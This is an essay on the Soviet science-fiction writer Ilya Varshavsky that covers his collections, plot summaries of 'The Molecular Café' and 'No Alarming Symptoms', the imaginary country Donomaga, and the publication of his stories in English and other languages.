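Varshavsky began his science-fiction career with "Robby" (1962), but in 1929 he had already published a book of sketches, *Around the World Without a Ticket*, with his brother Dmitry and Nikolai Slepnev, who edited the Leningrad youth newspaper *Smena*. The literary scholar O. P. Kulik mentions the book in parentheses in *Пародийная научная фантастика* ("Parodic Science Fiction"), an article comparing Varshavsky with a younger humorist, Boris Stern.

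If Varshavsky was born in December 1908, he was twenty when the book appeared. The title suggests young men working their passage, so it may draw on his first voyages. He had written for print before he designed diesel engines, which is hard to reconcile with Levin's statement that he became interested in literature at the factory. His son may have challenged him to write later in life, but by then he had already been published and had apparently stopped writing for more than thirty years.

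### The five collections

Varshavsky published five collections of stories in his lifetime, the number that Margins also gives.

| Year | Title | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | *The Molecular Café* | Lenizdat, Leningrad |
| 1965 | *The Man Who Saw the Antiworld* | Znanie, Moscow |
| 1966 | *The Sun Sets in Donomaga* | Molodaya Gvardiya, Moscow |
| 1970 | *The Dream Shop* | Lenizdat, Leningrad |
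| 1972 | *No Alarming Symptoms* | Molodaya Gvardiya, Moscow |

Kulik dates *The Molecular Café* to 1966 and calls it Varshavsky's first collection. These can't both be true, because Kulik's own references include the 134-page collection from 1965. Kulik may have confused the first book with the third. *Russian and Soviet Science Fiction in English Translation*, a bibliography by Terra and Philmus (1991), gives some support to the earlier date by placing the title story in 1964, with a question mark. Soviet publishers printed the print run in the back of each book, but neither source records it for any of the five, so it is hard to say how widely people read them.

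He published three books in three years, which was fast given that he probably still had a job. The four-year gap that followed began in the same year as the party's memorandum against science-fiction publishing. The timing may be a coincidence, since he could have run out of stories to publish.

The Leningrad critics Brandis and Dmitrevsky wrote the preface to the 1965 volume, so they knew his work well by then. Their public support must have helped a new author with a taste for satire.

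Most of the stories are short and end with a reversal. In "The Man Who Saw the Antiworld", a man claims to have glimpsed the antiworld in visions, but it turns out he had been drinking too much. Varshavsky reversed the twist in "Mutual Understanding Is Impossible", where a psychiatric patient diagnosed as schizophrenic really has been in touch with another civilisation. In both, the reader learns only at the end whether anything fantastic has happened.

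Some of Varshavsky's other stories are parodies. Kulik admires two detective pastiches for how well they imitate Arthur Conan Doyle and Georges Simenon. In "The Secrets of the Genre" and "Lectures on Parapsychology", Varshavsky makes fun of a form by showing how it works. A. F. Britikov, who wrote a history of the Soviet science-fiction novel in 1970, called these stories "anti-fantastic", meaning that their real subject was other people's science fiction.

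### "The Molecular Café"

The title story of the first collection takes up only four pages in English. A small boy, Mishka, has behaved so well for a week that the electronic calculator of his conduct shows "excellent", and his parents let him choose a treat. He chooses a café that synthesises food from oil. His mother, Lyulya, prefers food made from light oil to food made from dark, although the newspapers say there is no difference. (Her name may be an affectionate version of Luella, the name of Varshavsky's wife.)

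Customers dial the number of a dish, and it forms on the plate. For anything not on the menu, they put an antenna on their heads and imagine it. Mishka imagines pickled cucumbers, herring, whipped cream and raspberry jam together, then pokes at the result and wonders why a combination of the best things is so horrible. His father tries to imagine a drop of cognac in his drink. A red signal comes on, and a robot on a screen tells him the café doesn't make such things.

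Nobody suffers in this future, and the family is kind and well fed. Its worst problem is a plate of herring and cream. One machine marks the child's behaviour and another checks the father's thoughts for alcohol, and neither parent finds this odd. Varshavsky wrote the story in the cheerful voice of Soviet fiction about the coming abundance, so a reader could take it as a harmless joke about food. Kulik lists natural food, along with sky, sun and company, among the things Varshavsky's characters miss.

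### "No Alarming Symptoms"

The title story of the last collection is much darker. The summary below is based on Tsveta Peeva's Bulgarian translation, whose copyright line dates the original to 1964, eight years before the collection appeared.

The physiologist Leroy and his assistant Kreps are rebuilding Olaf Clarence, a hundred-year-old mathematician, in a bath of regenerating solution. His kidneys have worn out within fifty years of the last repair, so Leroy and Kreps repair them and correct the hereditary fault as well. The control version of their genetic program gives 93 per cent coverage, and Leroy decides to risk it.

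Kreps finds the work disgusting, above all the renewal of memory, and complains that everyone now has to obey a "caste of immortals". Leroy replies that Kreps, at thirty, has spent twenty-five years growing up and studying and only five working. To be of real use, he would need four more degrees, in mathematics, cybernetics, biochemistry and biophysics, and then years of experience. Leroy argues that scientific problems are multiplying faster than anyone can learn to solve them, so humanity will decline unless its best minds get more than one lifetime. He adds that people cheer when doctors rejuvenate a heart or a liver but protest when they rejuvenate a memory.

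Clarence wakes delighted with his body. His brain has been failing him, and he hasn't written an article for a year, so he looks forward to the second operation, which the doctors call inversion. They insert two hundred electrodes and connect them to a machine that goes through his memories one by one. It compares each with a program, then keeps, shortens or wipes it, to free enough room for another fifty years of mathematics.

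The machine discards the scientist's memory of a broken jar of jam because it contains only fear and a child's first sense that things don't last. It also discards a beating from schoolmates, but keeps the day he beat an enemy bloody on a riverbank, because a scientist needs confidence and the joy of victory as much as a boxer does. Because love stimulates the imagination, it keeps one picture of his wife Elsa, in a white dress against a tree trunk, asking whether he will finally decide to kiss her. It discards the rest of their courtship and reduces his first lecture to a date and an outline.

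Then the machine reaches the memory of the death of his son, a cosmonaut. It runs its analysis to the limit and checks the result against the program again, while Leroy watches the panel and wonders what is wrong. At last a relay clicks and the memory is gone. Relieved, Leroy tells Kreps to check the next day that nobody has muddled the program. He says he is as tired as God on the sixth day and suggests going to a cabaret.

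In the street the new Clarence kneels to smell some roses, and a passing girl has to remind him of the words "roses" and "flowers". At a seminar he interrupts an elderly colleague, Levy, who is proving Langren's theorem (Varshavsky seems to have invented it). Clarence shows that Levy's equation reduces to an identity, such as x = x, which is true for any x and so proves nothing. He advises Levy not to take on work beyond his abilities, and again sees the image of the beaten boy on the riverbank.

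At home he asks Elsa whether the young man in a spacesuit pictured above her bed is a new admirer. She says it is their son Henry. He replies that he remembers everything perfectly and that they never had children. She has baked a cake for their seventy-fifth wedding anniversary, and he corrects the number, since they are both a hundred. When she begs him to remember what happened on that date, he recalls an examination with three questions. He concludes that her brain is overloaded and offers to book her the same operation.

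By morning she has poisoned herself with morphine. Kneeling beside her, Clarence understands for a moment that he has sold his soul to become a calculating machine. But thoughts of the theorem, the formulas and the pleasure of beating Levy return, and he reaches for the sheet of paper on the table. By the time Leroy telephones at noon to ask how he is, Clarence has covered her death certificate with equations and thinks he has proved the theorem. He says he feels splendid and is too busy to talk. Leroy tells Kreps there are no alarming symptoms.

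The ending works because Leroy is right by his own test. He wanted a productive mathematician and has one. He checks for damage by asking the patient how he feels, but the operation has removed most of what would have made the patient feel bad. The machine does the cutting, but people chose what it should keep, and it stalls over the one memory any parent would have refused to give up. Nobody mentions the check on the program again, so the reader never learns whether Clarence lost his son through a mistake or because the program worked as intended.

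Kulik describes this as a general concern of Varshavsky's. A person without feelings or memories, even painful ones, becomes a biological mechanism, and people in the stories think mechanically as often as computers do. Clarence is a clearer example than Robby, who picked up some bad habits from his family. Kulik also finds quiet sadness in the Americans Robert Sheckley and Ray Bradbury, but irony that turns into open laughter in Varshavsky. That description fits his parodies, but it hardly fits a story that ends with formulas on a death certificate.

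Varshavsky gave Leroy better arguments than Kreps, which is a reason not to treat Kreps as the author's spokesman. Kulik cites no preface or interview in which Varshavsky gave his own views on thinking machines, so we can only infer them from his fiction. He had spent his working life improving machines, and may have worried less about them than about the people who write their instructions.

### Where is Donomaga?

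The country's name, Donomaga, comes up once in "No Alarming Symptoms". Kreps asks whether Leroy is afraid of losing the "competition". Leroy answers that he doesn't care which social system wins, because he knows his price and anyone he agrees to work for will pay it. Kreps calls him a mercenary scientist and tells him that, in that case, he should speak of the fate of Donomaga, not of all humanity.

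A Soviet censor would not have objected to this exchange. Under Khrushchev, "competition" was the official word for the peaceful contest between socialism and capitalism, so Donomaga appears to be on the capitalist side. The characters have Western names. A priest prays for the dead cosmonaut, reporters crowd the stairs, and the doctors relax at a cabaret. Leroy sells his skill to the highest bidder, and a privileged few live forever. Read this way, the story attacks what capitalism does to science, and it would have satisfied critics who wanted gloomy futures set abroad.

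But the plot doesn't need any of those details. Leroy mainly argues that knowledge grows while a human life stays the same length, which is as true in Leningrad as anywhere else. He wants people to do more work every year, and do it more intensively and productively, which a Soviet reader could hear at any factory meeting. The Soviet Union also treated its leading scientists as a national resource and gave them privileges that other citizens lacked. When the story was written, only the Soviet Union and the United States had sent people into space, and the Soviet cosmonauts were more famous.

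"A Raid Takes Place at Midnight" is also set abroad, but its troubles would have been familiar to Soviet readers. At the start of the Bulgarian version, police chief Patrick Reich visits a computing centre whose white panels and coloured lights remind him of cocktail-mixing machines. He disapproves of the operators' make-up and of the decision to buy a computer, which he blames on a ministry that pays too much attention to the newspapers. Many Soviet managers were pressed to accept computers in the 1960s for much the same reason.

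Kulik reads Varshavsky more broadly, as a pessimist about progress itself who thought that better technology does not make people better and often goes with moral decline. This explains more of "No Alarming Symptoms" than the anti-capitalist reading does, since Elsa's death results from the operation and not from who paid for it. But this doesn't mean Donomaga was a code name for the Soviet Union. Varshavsky may have meant his satire of the West sincerely and also thought that his own country could make the same mistakes, and an invented country let him avoid choosing between the two targets.

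### Was a Soviet dystopia unusual?

EBSCO bases its suggestion that Varshavsky was an exception on Asimov's remark about other Soviet authors. Asimov introduced two American anthologies of Soviet stories, both published in 1962. If his remark comes from one of those introductions, he was describing fiction written before Varshavsky had published a book and before most of the decade's Soviet dystopias.

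Several other Soviet writers took up similar themes. Terra and Philmus date Sever Gansovsky's "Day of Wrath" to 1964, the year of Varshavsky's "No Alarming Symptoms". It is about laboratory creatures that can do advanced mathematics but have no compassion, so he and Varshavsky were working on nearly the same idea. The Strugatskys described a rich country stupefied by pleasure in *The Final Circle of Paradise* (1965), and a planet whose rulers control people's minds with radiation in *Prisoners of Power* (1969). Yevgeny Zamyatin had written *We*, the model for many later dystopias, in the first years of Soviet rule, but no Soviet publisher would print it until the late 1980s.

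Utopias make up most of Russia's earliest science fiction, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Russia*, but by the 1960s the genre had other uses. Tereshchenko's *Tropes of Alterity in Soviet and Polish Science Fiction (1957-1992)* (2024) treats the science fiction of the 1960s to 1980s as a political genre that investigates power and society. EBSCO's suggestion is therefore too strong. Varshavsky was more unusual in returning to one dystopian country from story to story, and in bringing a society to its end in a few pages. "The Sun Sets in Donomaga" is six pages long in English.

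### The books abroad

Varshavsky's stories reached English readers early. Terra and Philmus trace the anthology *Path into the Unknown* to a London edition of 1966, two years before the American one. It contains "Robby" and the three-page "The Conflict". They list twenty-one of his stories in English, the last from 1984.

In 1968 the Moscow publisher Mir, which produced Soviet books in foreign languages, issued an anthology called *The Molecular Cafe*. His story comes first, ahead of one by the Strugatskys, according to the contents list in The Mitr's *The Molecular Cafe (Soviet Science Fiction Stories)*, a post on a blog about Soviet books. The brothers wrote the preface and, according to Big Sky Library's catalogue entry *The Molecular Cafe*, also edited the volume, without credit in the book. If they chose the order and the title, this is better evidence of what they thought of Varshavsky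 than Levin's claim that he influenced them. But the publisher may have chosen the title, and a short comic story is a natural way to open a 279-page book.

Western editors also published his stories. The science-fiction scholar Darko Suvin included four in *Other Worlds, Other Seas* (1970), and Helen Saltz Jacobson translated four for *New Soviet Science Fiction* (1979). Mirra Ginsburg translated two more for anthologies of 1968 and 1970. The longest, "Cadet Ploshkin", fills thirty-two pages in a 1973 Mir anthology. "The Sun Sets in Donomaga" appeared in *World's Spring* (1981), and "No Alarming Symptoms" in *Aliens, Travellers and Other Strangers* (1984).

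Even that list is incomplete. Terra and Philmus record "Homunculus" only in a 1982 issue of the magazine *Soviet Literature*, but Author Wars' *Homunculus*, an entry on a book-listing site, also lists it in the November 1967 issue of *International Science Fiction*.

Despite all this, Terra and Philmus list no English book by Varshavsky alone. From 1977 the New York publisher Macmillan brought out volumes by several Soviet short-story writers, including Kir Bulychev, Dmitri Bilenkin and Viktor Kolupaev, and his neighbour Shefner got a book of two novellas. All four were alive and still publishing, but Varshavsky had died by then. Very short stories with twist endings are also easier to use as filler in an anthology than to sell as a book. English readers got his stories two or three at a time, with the spelling of his name and the titles varying by translator.

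They also got poor information about him. Terra and Philmus give his dates as 1903–73, adding a third possible birth year. Their year of death matches EBSCO's, so that mistake dates from 1991 or earlier. They also misprint the title of the 1984 story as "No Alarming Systems".

Elsewhere he did get books of his own, including a Polish collection and, in 1981, a Swedish one. The Georgi Bakalov publishing house in Varna published a Bulgarian collection, *No Alarming Symptoms*, compiled by Dimitar Peev, in 1980. Volunteers scanned it in 2008 and corrected the text the following year for a free online library. By 2010 a Russian website for old science fiction also had a section on him, where Kulik found an essay on Varshavsky's short stories by the critic V. L. Gopman.
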